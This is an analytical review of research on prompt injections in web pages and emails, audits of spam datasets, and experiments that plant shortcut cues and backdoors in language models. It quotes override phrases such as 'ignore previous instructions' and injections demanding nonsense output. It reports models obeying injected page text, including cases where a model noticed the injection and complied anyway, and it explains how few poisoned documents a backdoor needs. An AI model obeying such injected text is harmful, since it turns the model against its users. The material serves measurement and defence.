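The largest count comes from Barracuda, an email security vendor, which reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million salted phishing emails since April. All were part of one campaign offering expiring rewards, points and gift cards. The senders had hidden random stories, conversations and project notes in the emails, with many uses of harmless words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". The count is Barracuda's own, and it can't be converted into a rate because the company didn't say how many emails it had scanned. A million emails from one campaign are also much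 less informative than a million separate attempts, although Barracuda notes that attackers can now use AI to write different filler for every message.

### Searching a billion web pages

Researchers can search the web more systematically than email because Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes a new copy of two to three billion pages each month. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 copy, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

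The researchers started with phrases from earlier research on prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in other verbs and nouns to get 3,963 search phrases. Many of the matches came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches into groups with similar contexts, inspected examples from the groups, and examined the remaining unclear cases individually. They counted a match as real if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system rather than as a quotation or explanation.

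| | Matched a phrase | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual matches | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 | 48% |
| Hosts | 999 | 285 | 29% |

The 9,676 pages are about 8 in every million that the researchers searched. The 285 hosts are about 11 in every million.

The reviewers counted 43% of the matches as real, but this overstates how accurate phrase searching is. They didn't inspect matches in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and counted all of them as real. These account for 5,408 of the 12,075 matches counted as real. Without them, about 30% of the matches were real.

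Accepting the header matches was probably reasonable, because all of them were in non-standard fields, most often X-AI, where someone writing a tutorial has little reason to put an example. But a field's name alone does not show that it contains an injection. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search by the security company Signals Corps of the headers of 217 million pages from the September 2026 crawl. The search found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems, but only 30 of these sites attempted prompt injection, 22 of them as a prank. Almost all the others directed AI systems to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Khodayari and colleagues avoided most of this problem by searching for phrases rather than field names.

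A model trained on the text of web pages would never see the injections in headers, because headers aren't part of the page. Leaving them out reduces the count to 6,667 injections, or fewer than 6 per million pages. Some of the remaining injections are in comments, metadata and other code that programs often discard when they extract a page's text.

A phrase search gives only a lower bound on the number of prompt injections. It misses instructions in other languages, instructions inside images, and any wording the researchers didn't think of. A site can also show an injection only to certain AI agents and send Common Crawl an ordinary page. Khodayari and colleagues say the size of the missing part is unknown. Common Crawl also doesn't cover most social media, where people have found prompt injections too.

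Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job-listing and shopping sites had relatively high injection rates even in some of the more popular groups. A training set built mainly from popular sites would therefore probably contain fewer injections than a random sample of the web.

### Copies and motives

Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two indexes of machines connected to the internet, which brought their total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They retrieved only matching records from those indexes, so the extra cases help describe injections but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

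Most of the 15,387 cases are copies or near-copies. The researchers grouped them by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all cases. The most common template, a command for the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, a request for a story about a topic that changes from page to page, appears on 1,463 pages. Those pages come from only two hosts, so they are much closer to two observations than to 1,463.

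The sites' own operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Contributors, such as people posting job adverts, wrote 17.6%, and commenters wrote 1.8%. Many operators want to keep bots away or expose them. Across all three sources, 4,093 injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to identify bots. One job advert, for example, includes an instruction for AI systems to start any application with "I AM A BOT".

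The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt whatever system read the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. One page contains a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. There were 1,521 injections meant to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and 13 meant to extract secrets. An injection can belong to more than one group. All are evasive text in the sense that they are meant to steer an automated reader, but few are attacks on the person using it.

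Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that irrelevant output was the most common aim, at 28.6% of the injections in its own monitoring data. But the two studies' figures for visibility differ widely. Visible plain text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods Unit 42 recorded. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of their 15,387 injections, although another 1,583 had disappeared by then. The figures differ partly because Unit 42's list of delivery methods doesn't include headers, which held about half of the injections in the other study. The two teams also used different collections, and Unit 42 published percentages without a total, so it's hard to say how much weight its figure deserves.

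Injections often stay in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from about a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Someone who combines several years of web crawls will therefore collect many injections more than once unless they remove duplicates.

### How often models obey

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every response and found that the models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

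| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8.0%, for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) reading plain text. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the other formats preserve signs that an instruction was hidden, such as comment markers and styling, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. That's plausible, but the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some models couldn't process the whole page in these much longer formats and never produced a usable answer.

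In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious injected instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

These rates come from a sample of distinct wordings, so a template copied thousands of times counts the same as one used once. They therefore don't predict how often a model browsing the web would obey the injections it encountered. The trials also used a single task and gave the model no tools. A system that can send emails or make purchases might behave differently, and one mistake could do much more harm than a bad summary.

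### Growth in malicious injections

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and then had people review the results. As in the other study, most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles.

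Most of the remaining injections were crude. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI summaries include some useful context. Some sites tried to deter AI agents, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several sites included commands to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

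Google repeated the search on different monthly copies and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't yet good evidence of a trend. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the category could have grown from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The total can also jump because one site with hundreds of identical injections enters the crawl, even though only one person has done anything new.

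### Why a count isn't evidence of learning

A classifier learns from differences between labels, but most of these counts cover only one label or none. Neither Dalmiere et al. nor Betts et al. examined legitimate mail, and web pages in Common Crawl have no labels such as "spam" or "ham". Even a count that covered both labels would not account for how the engineer prepared the text.

The number of salted emails in a dataset doesn't determine what a filter learns from them. Suppose an engineer trains a filter on the million phishing emails that Barracuda detected and a million ordinary ones. If the training program reads all the text in the code, it will find "puppy" far more often in the phishing emails, and the filter may start blocking mail from dog trainers. If the engineer removes hidden text first, the word won't affect the filter. If the engineer instead adds a feature that records whether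 an email hides text, the filter may learn a useful rule about phishing. Similarly, detectors could have learned a bad rule, a good one or nothing from the 4 to 7% of messages that a language model flagged in standard email datasets.

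## An audit of three email datasets by a language model

The figures of 4 to 7% come from the January 2026 study by Bobe and colleagues at a US Navy laboratory. They fine-tuned three language models to detect spam and phishing, used one of them to search the datasets for deceptive text and wrong labels, and examined which words most influenced its predictions. The study is good evidence that old email datasets contain lookalike text, but it only weakly supports the claim that any model learned a rule from that text.

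### The datasets and models

Bobe and colleagues picked three datasets that they expected to differ in style and age. Enron-Spam has about 33,700 emails from the early 2000s, split almost evenly between spam and legitimate email. According to a project page at TU Wien, the legitimate emails came mainly from the inboxes of six employees of the energy company Enron. The spam came from several places, including the SpamAssassin collection. SpamAssassin is also the second dataset, with about 6,600 emails from technical mailing lists, newsletters and personal correspondence. The third is a newer set of more than 18,600 emails, which Bobe and colleagues call the Modern Phishing Corpus. They wrongly describe it as consisting only of phishing attacks from around 2020.

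The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and a variant of Mistral with 12 billion parameters. To fine-tune them cheaply, the researchers compressed each model's weights to 4 bits, left those weights fixed, and trained a small number of extra ones. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned one computes

h = W₀x + BAx

Only B and A change during training. B has only 16 columns and A has only 16 rows, so they contain far fewer numbers than W₀.

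Each model went through this twice, once with only Enron emails and once with all three datasets combined. Each model was prompted to answer with a single word, SPAM or LEGIT, and any answer that began with something else counted as wrong.

### How well the models did

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of emails given a label that really have it) with recall (the share of emails with that label that the model finds):

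F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bobe and colleagues averaged it over the two labels, weighting each by how common it was.

| Model | Enron: before training | Enron: after Enron-only training | Combined: before training | Combined: after combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

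Llama scored 0.78 on held-out Enron emails and 0.66 on held-out emails from all three datasets. The paper attributes the drop to a failure to cope with diverse data, but the scores come from different test sets and aren't directly comparable. It's fairer to compare each score with Llama's score before training. Llama gained 0.34 on Enron and only 0.08 on the combined emails, so it does seem to have learned little from the combined data. This is a problem with learning the training collections, and because the test emails came from those same collections, it isn't evidence about how Llama would handle new mail.

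Bobe and colleagues planned to test every model on each dataset separately, which would have shown how the Enron-only models handled mail from elsewhere. However, they published only one score for each trained model, and none of those scores measures the failure to generalise that the flagged text is supposed to explain.

Gemma's score of 0.60 is odd for a different reason. A model overfitted to Enron should do well on held-out Enron mail, but this one got 36% of it wrong. The Enron-only training probably just went badly, since the same base model did much better on Enron after combined training. If the combined test set mixed the datasets in proportion to their size, about 60% of it was Enron mail, and Gemma's overall error rate of 8.7% means it got at most 14% of that mail wrong.

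Enron isn't a hard dataset either. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier on two versions of it and got F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on held-out emails. Even naive Bayes reached 0.95. Two commercial language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored 0.90 to 0.94 without any training on the task. The three models that Bobe and colleagues used got only 49 to 56% of Enron emails right before fine-tuning, about the same as guessing. Something seems to have gone wrong with the models, the prompts or that copy of the data. Chain letters are an unlikely cause, because other classifiers learn so well from the same emails.

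Asking for a one-word answer may be part of the problem. Lin, Liu and Fan (2025), in *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models*, studied models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. When asked for a single word, the models strongly favoured one label whatever the email contained, and fine-tuning on bare labels helped very little. Training on explanations as well as labels worked far better, raising the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on SpamAssassin to 97%, compared with 65% from prompting alone.

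Bobe and colleagues tried something similar on the combined data, training the models to name warning signs such as threats or requests for passwords before they answered. Llama's F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.73, but Mistral's fell from 0.84 to 0.76 and Gemma's from 0.91 to 0.70. Llama's average precision was 99.9%, but its accuracy was only 57%. If Llama had given every email in a mixed test set one of the two labels, near-perfect precision on both would have meant near-perfect accuracy. Most likely, it gave no usable label for about 43% of the emails. If so, its score depends heavily on whether it followed the required format.

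### The search for deceptive text

For the adversarial audit, Bobe and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned Gemma to act as a security auditor and look for hidden instructions or text designed to trick a language model into misclassifying an email. The prompt included examples, such as a sentence calling the email legitimate, an instruction to ignore earlier prompts, and text hidden in code or comments. Gemma had to answer yes or no and give a short reason.

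| Dataset | Emails checked | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 601 | 38 | 6.3% |
| Enron-Spam | 6,622 | 242 | 3.7% |
| Newer phishing set | 3,727 | 265 | 7.1% |
| Total | 10,950 | 545 | 5.0% |

The researchers then read flagged Enron emails and found that many were forwarded jokes, chain letters and other informal messages, with phrases such as "see the attachment". They concluded that their model "learns a spurious correlation by incorrectly associating instructive or unusual formatting with legitimacy". They recommended rigorously filtering such text out of training data.

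The auditor probably read only the emails held out for testing, in which case no model in the study had trained on any of the flagged ones. The number of emails it checked in each dataset is exactly one-fifth, rounded up, of the number that Bobe and colleagues checked for wrong labels. Standard software produces the same number when it sets aside 20% of a dataset for testing. The training emails presumably include similar messages, but the study has no count of them.

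### What the flags could be

*SOK*, a review of phishing research (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019), dates the emails in both SpamAssassin and Enron to the early 2000s, about two decades before anyone could have expected an instruction-following language model to read their mail. Therefore, none of the 280 flags in those two datasets can meet the prompt's criteria.

Some of the flagged text could still have been written to evade the filters of the time, since both datasets contain plenty of spam. It may be hard to recognise now because the version of Enron-Spam that TU Wien describes has no HTML tags, so a paragraph that a spammer hid in white letters would look like an ordinary part of the message. Bobe and colleagues don't mention finding any such padding, but they describe only the Enron flags and give no counts by type.

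The audit also has the usual problem of a search for something rare, which is that false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. Let π be the share of emails that contain the target, s the share of those that the auditor flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of harmless emails that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate). Out of all the emails, the auditor correctly flags πs and wrongly flags (1 − π)f. The share of flags that are right is therefore

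precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that 0.1% of the 10,950 emails contain the target, and that the auditor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would correctly flag about 10 of the 11 real cases, but it would also flag about 547 harmless emails. That makes about 557 flags, or 5% of the emails, and under 2% of the flags would be right. The real audit flagged 545 emails, which is close to the total in this example. An auditor with the same false positive rate would flag about as many even if no emails contained the target.

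The formula can also be turned round to work out π from the share of emails flagged:

π = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the sensitivity is 90%, the observed 5.0% could mean any of the following.

| False positive rate | Emails that contain the target | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 81% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 41% |
| 4.9% | 0.09% | under 2% |

Choosing between these rows requires running the same prompt on emails known to be clean. Bobe and colleagues report no such control, but their two older datasets can serve as one because neither can contain text aimed at a language model. Every flag in those datasets is a false positive for such text, so the false positive rate is about 4% on Enron and 6% on SpamAssassin. The newer dataset's flag rate of 7% is barely higher, and a slight difference in email style could easily explain the gap.

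The false positives are interesting as possible examples of lookalike text. But the number of flags doesn't measure the number of chain letters, because Gemma wasn't asked to flag them. It may have left hundreds of them unflagged, and some of its flags may have nothing to do with requests or instructions.

### From a flagged email to a rule

A classifier can learn from a chain letter only if the letter's phrases appear more often under one label, and Bobe and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged emails were ham and how many were spam. A balanced fifth of Enron would contain about 3,300 of each. If 200 of the 242 flagged emails were ham, flagged text would be nearly five times as common in ham as in spam, and a model could well learn from the difference.

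Forwarded jokes are plausibly more common in ham than in spam, because Enron's employees sent them to one another. That's less plausible for "see the attachment", because spammers also want people to open attachments.

The comparison between datasets doesn't support the claim either. Enron had the lowest share of flagged emails. If flagged text makes detectors worse, adding the other two datasets should have lowered their scores, but Gemma and Mistral both scored higher after combined training. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the test sets differed and the added data could have affected the scores in other ways.

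Bobe and colleagues also describe Enron in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say they chose it because it is a uniform collection of formal, professional writing, but in explaining the models' failures they call it "saturated with informal content". A flag rate of 4% fits the first description better.

They didn't retrain a model without the flagged emails, which is the experiment that would settle the matter.

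### Which words drove the predictions

The study's most direct evidence about what a model learned comes from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the words of a text. Let v(S) be the probability of spam that the model gives when it sees only the words in the set S. For an email with n words, the contribution of a word w is

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with w added) − v(S) ]

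where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. In effect, the method adds the words one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that w makes.

For example, suppose an email has two words, and the probability of spam is 50% with neither word, 90% with "FREE" alone, 20% with "Security" alone, and 40% with both. "FREE" raises the probability by 40 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added second, so its average contribution is +30. "Security" lowers it by 30 or 50 points, so its average contribution is −40. The two contributions add up to −10, which is the change from 50% to 40%. A real email has far too many combinations of words to try, so Bobe and colleagues used a version of the method that estimates the contributions from groups of words.

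They applied it to the Gemma model trained on the combined data. They report that its most common error was to classify professional newsletters and technical discussions as legitimate when the label was spam. In their example, the words "Security" and "Industry News" in a SearchSecurity newsletter pushed the prediction towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They infer that the model treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimate mail and other styles as signs of spam.

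That would be a dangerous rule in a phishing detector, because many phishing emails imitate corporate messages. But the evidence for it is thin. An analyst picked the examples by hand, and Bobe and colleagues themselves call the analysis a snapshot. The newsletter example is also debatable, since people sign up for trade newsletters and many would call this one legitimate.

More importantly, this rule differs from the one that chain letters are supposed to teach. A model that treats only formal writing as legitimate should tend to flag a forwarded joke. The claim about lookalike text requires the model to treat informal messages as legitimate when they tell the reader to do something. A model could learn both rules, each for a different kind of email, but no published example shows a phrase like "forward this" making the model more likely to classify an email as legitimate.

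The origin of the ham is a simpler explanation for the rule about style. If much of the ham in a training set comes from one company's offices, office style predicts the label, as "george" does in *Spambase*. Deleting the jokes and chain letters could strengthen that cue, because the remaining ham would be more uniformly formal.

Bobe and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on as it processes each word. They compared a legitimate email with copies that each differed in one way, such as an added threat. One head linked a call to action in the subject line to the greeting "Dear Valued Customer", another connected the words of a threat, and a third followed the digits of a numerical web address. An attention pattern shows only where a head draws information from, so these results don't establish the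 direct causal link between a component and a security feature that the researchers claim. To show that a head affects the verdict, they would have had to disable it and see whether the prediction changed. Even if the heads do affect the verdict, they respond to real signs of phishing, so they aren't evidence that the model learned a bad rule.

### Labels that the model disputed

In a separate audit, Bobe and colleagues looked for mislabeled emails. They flagged an email whenever the Gemma model trained on the combined data predicted a different label with more than 91% confidence.

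| Dataset | Emails checked | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 3,002 | 19 | 0.6% |
| Enron-Spam | 33,107 | 5,777 | 17% |
| Newer phishing set | 18,634 | 4,038 | 22% |
| Total | 54,743 | 9,834 | 18% |

They call these potential mislabels and say people would need to check them, but in their conclusion they refer to "significant label noise (17-22%)" without this caveat.

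Some labels are certainly wrong. Bobe and colleagues quote two SpamAssassin emails that are labelled legitimate, one that begins "Dear Sir. First, I must solicit your confidence in this transaction" and another that promises "SERIOUS MONEY". They place the first email in the test set in one passage and in the training set in another. If it was in the training set, Gemma was trained on the wrong label for this scam and still classified it as spam. That would be weak evidence against the idea that a few misleading emails are enough to make a model classify badly.

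An overall error rate of 18% is much harder to believe, because the same model, Gemma, agreed with 91.3% of the held-out labels in the combined test set. If 18% of labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would agree with only 82% of them. The 8.7% of held-out labels that Gemma disagreed with include cases in which it wasn't confident. If the held-out emails were a representative fifth of the total, then for the overall rate to reach 18%, Gemma must have confidently disagreed with at least 20% of the labels in the other four-fifths, which it had trained on. Models normally agree more with labels they have trained on than with held-out ones.

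The two figures could be consistent if the combined test set had an unusual mix of emails. But more than half of the set would have had to come from SpamAssassin to bring the rate of disagreement down to 8.7%, and SpamAssassin supplied only about 5% of the audited emails. Bobe and colleagues may also have run the audit with a different prompt or version of the model, but they don't mention one.

Other researchers' results also count against widespread random labeling errors. *An Explainable Transformer-based Model for Phishing Email Detection* (Uddin and Sarker, 2024) reports that DistilBERT, a small language model, agreed with 97.5% of held-out labels on what appears to be the newer phishing set. If 22% of the labels were wrong at random, agreement above 78% would be next to impossible. On Enron, the same kind of model scored 0.99 in tests by Pajola and colleagues.

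A model can reproduce wrong labels if they follow a pattern, such as a collection labeling every newsletter spam, or if copies of an email appear in both the training and test data. But Gemma trained on these labels too, so it should have learned many of the same patterns and left those emails unflagged. Most of the 9,834 flags are probably Gemma's mistakes or the result of some fault in the audit.

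### Where the newer phishing set came from

Bobe and colleagues add that in the flagged cases, Gemma predicted spam but the label was legitimate. The newer set therefore contains at least 4,038 emails labeled legitimate, although it is supposed to contain only phishing.

Their reference leads to "Phishing Email Detection", a dataset on the data-sharing website Kaggle. Hugging Face's *Phishing Email Dataset*, a direct copy, identifies the creator only as a user called Cyber Cop. The Kaggle description, which Baselight's *Phishing Email Detection* reproduces, gives no source or date for the emails.

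About 61% of the "phishing corpus" is probably legitimate mail, judging from two studies that used datasets of almost exactly the same size. Uddin and Sarker used a Kaggle dataset of 11,322 safe emails and 7,328 phishing emails. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) lists one from 2023 with 11,283 legitimate emails and 7,323 phishing emails. Both totals are within 50 of the 18,634 emails that Bobe and colleagues audited, and removing empty or duplicate entries could easily account for the differences.

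Much of it may not be modern either. The sample that Uddin and Sarker print includes a safe email titled "enron actuals for june 30, 2000" and two others about gas deliveries in August 2000 and April 2001. One email labelled phishing reads "webcam dating is hot please no more", which looks like ordinary spam. Pajola and colleagues also found a Kaggle dataset called "Phishing Email Detection" with no stated source. A user had commented that its emails came from Enron.

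This weakens the study's conclusion that diverse training data made Gemma a better detector. Enron-Spam and the newer set make up about 95% of the combined data, and both seem to contain Enron mail. If some emails appear in both, a model could have been trained on an email from one dataset and tested on the same email from the other. That would raise its score without making it better at judging new mail. Bobe and colleagues don't report checking for such overlap. The 265 flags in the newer set are also harder to interpret, since nobody knows how many of those emails are old office mail.

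Even so, Bobe and colleagues read emails the auditor had flagged and found jokes and chain letters among them, so Enron does contain lookalike text. Few other researchers seem to have asked whether such text affects a detector. Bobe and colleagues' hypothesis is also testable. If chain letters in the training data taught a model to trust requests to forward a message, adding such a request to a phishing email should make the model more likely to classify the email as legitimate.

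## Experiments with planted cues and searches for accidental ones

Researchers have run this kind of test by planting cues in film reviews. They insert something irrelevant to the task, such as an actor's name, into a known share of the training texts with one label. After training, they insert the same cue into test texts with the opposite label. If the model makes more mistakes on these than on the unaltered texts, the cue caused the extra mistakes, because nothing else changed. The design can show that a model can learn a cue that appears in a given share of the training texts, but not how often real text contains such cues.

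### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, cut film reviews down to two sentences and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify 24,862 of them as positive or negative. In a few of the positive reviews, they replaced an actor's name with that of a chosen actor, such as Tom Hanks. They put a different actor's name into the same number of negative reviews. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, with the original names and with each planted name.

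When each planted name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the "negative" name. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" name. The average drop was therefore

½ × [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] ≈ 33 percentage points

These figures are averages over four models, each trained with a different pair of actors, and the results varied a lot between models. The table shows the change in accuracy on negative reviews, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped in the positive name.

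| Training reviews with the name | Morgan Freeman | Meryl Streep | Tom Hanks | Cate Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (about 2) | +1.3 | +2.1 | −0.7 | −5.5 |
| 0.03% (about 7) | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −7.2 |
| 0.1% (24) | −15.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −14.9 |
| 0.3% (72) | −24.1 | −51.3 | −41.0 | −29.6 |
| 1% (about 250) | −81.8 | −67.8 | −70.3 | −73.1 |

At 1%, the models relied almost entirely on the name and got 93 to 99% of these reviews wrong. At 0.1%, two names had a large effect and two had almost none. Each result comes from a single trained model, so chance variation in training may explain the difference as well as anything about the actors does. Blanchett's name lowered accuracy by 5.5 points after only about two planted reviews, which suggests that part of the effect came from other text, perhaps real reviews that mention her.

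An ordinary held-out test would have missed all this, because on reviews with their original names the models averaged about 77% accuracy whether the planted names made up 0.01% or 1% of the training data. Counting words might have missed it too. Under the strict test that Gardner and colleagues used, even a perfectly consistent word must occur 25 times to be flagged, and two of the models learned a name from 24 occurrences.

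A model can learn a cue even if it sometimes appears with the other label. Eshuijs and colleagues also let a name appear under both labels, at a rate of 0.1%. When 80% of its occurrences were under one label, accuracy still dropped by 4 points on reviews that contained the name but had the other label. In the invented spam example, "forward this" appeared in 0.2% of messages, and 91% of those were ham, so it falls in the range where GPT-2 sometimes learned a name as a cue.

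But email probably gives the model more evidence to classify by. Two sentences of a film review often contain little opinion, and GPT-2 got nearly a quarter of the unaltered ones wrong, which left many errors that the name could help correct. Classifiers trained on Enron get nearly all of the held-out mail right, so a stray phrase would improve their accuracy less.

To find where in the model the name has its effect, Eshuijs and colleagues ran a trained model on a review with the planted name and on a copy with a random one. In the original run, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the copy, and recorded how much the prediction changed. Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads in the last layers. Early layers retrieve information about the name, and these heads then use it to shift the prediction towards one label. When the researchers disabled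 the heads in one model, the average drop shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by less than a point.

The method works best for strong cues. With fewer planted reviews, more components were involved, and the most important head responded similarly to planted and random names. A weak cue from natural text could be just as hard to locate.

### Style, topic and model size

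Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted single-word, style and topic cues in Yelp reviews, beer reviews and short texts labelled by emotion. For the style cue, a language model rewrote the texts in formal or casual English, with higher-rated texts more likely to be formal. For one topic cue, they added a comment about the beer's aroma, with the same rating, to each review of its mouthfeel.

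They then compared each model's F1 on test texts that followed the planted pattern with its F1 on texts that reversed it. The table shows the drop for BERT (a small model from 2018) and three versions of Meta's Llama.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" (Yelp) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Formal or casual style (Yelp) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
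| Formal or casual style (emotions) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Name of a country or a city (emotions) | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Matching opinion of the aroma (beer) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The Llama models usually did better than BERT, but larger models weren't always more robust. "Honestly" misled the 13-billion-parameter model far more than the 7-billion one. Llama 3, which is newer and trained on more data, did worse than Llama 2 7B on style in the Yelp reviews and on the aroma cue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may be better at detecting subtle cues, including bad ones. Another possible explanation is that Llama 2 7B looked robust because it learned less from the training data. It scored only 0.51 on the Yelp reviews even when "honestly" was a helpful cue, compared with 0.63 for BERT. These models date from 2018 to 2024, and the results may not carry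 over to much larger current ones.

The drops also overstate how harmful the cues would be in most real data. "Honestly" appeared in every five-star review, in no one-star review and at intermediate rates in between, so it would appear in about half of all reviews if the ratings were equally common. Reducing its frequency by up to 40% shrank the gap in most cases. The comparison also combines the cue's help on one set of texts with its harm on the other, whereas the film-review experiment used unaltered reviews as the baseline.

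An email dataset may come close to these conditions for style, though, when its legitimate messages come from offices and its spam from advertisers. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that a detector could learn to treat formal writing as a sign that a message is legitimate, as Bobe and colleagues inferred from their newsletter example. They offer less support for the idea that occasional chain letters teach a detector to treat requests to forward a message the same way.

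### Number, proportion and consistency

In other experiments, researchers plant backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. They found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their proportion. Roughly the same number was enough for small and large models, although the large ones trained on far more clean text. A low rate of adversarial text in a web crawl is therefore not reassuring by itself, because a few pages per million can add up to thousands of documents.

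The trigger can be an ordinary word. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models across ten participants, who each trained on their own data and pooled the results. When 10% of the data contained the word "Firstly" with a planted response, the models gave that response to 94 to 99.5% of test questions containing the word. Nonsense triggers such as "cf" and "tq" worked about as well, at 93 to 98%. The researchers call "Firstly" a natural trigger, but they planted it, so the result does not measure how often such rules arise by accident.

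Thresholds from one experiment don't carry over to another. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, planting the trigger in 2% of every participant's data made the attack succeed more than 70% of the time. When only one participant in ten had planted data, and it made up a tenth of that participant's share, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. That would be about 1% of all the data, the same rate at which GPT-2 relied almost completely on an actor's name. The experiments used different tasks, models and training methods, and a filter trained on email could have yet another threshold.

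These rates aren't directly comparable with the 3.7% of Enron emails that Bobe and colleagues' auditor flagged. A planted trigger repeats the same words with the same label every time, so each example pushes the model's weights in much the same direction. The flagged emails had varied wording and may have included both ham and spam. Different phrases affect different weights, and examples with opposite labels push the weights in opposite directions.

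Zhou and colleagues have direct evidence that varying a cue's wording weakens the shortcut a model learns. In one version of their experiment, they replaced "honestly" with a random choice from 15 similar expressions, such as "frankly speaking", without changing how often a cue appeared. F1 dropped less with the varied wording in seven of eight comparisons. On the emotion data, BERT's F1 dropped by 0.34 instead of 0.48, so it still learned much of the pattern.

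Another advantage of backdoor experiments over natural text is that the planted response is usually wrong for the rest of the input, so only the trigger predicts it. By contrast, a chain letter among office mail normally contains plenty of other evidence that a colleague sent it.

Some natural text recurs, such as a widely copied chain letter or a spam template. How often particular phrases recur under one label is therefore more informative than the share of odd-looking messages in a collection.

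### Searching for triggers nobody planted

Instead of planting a trigger, researchers can search a finished model for one. A natural backdoor is a feature that works like a planted trigger in a model that nobody tampered with, either through its training data or through its training procedure. To find one, a program looks for a trigger t that minimises

average over inputs x of loss(f(x with t added), y)

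where f is the model and y is the label that the searcher wants it to give. The usual measure of success is the share of inputs that the model assigns to y only after the trigger is added.

In an early example for text, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace and colleagues searched for short word sequences that would mislead a model on many inputs at once. For models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, effective triggers included words such as "nobody", which were already associated with the label "contradiction" in the training data, so the search had rediscovered a dataset artifact. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later reported natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor, mainly in image classifiers but also in a downloadable language model.

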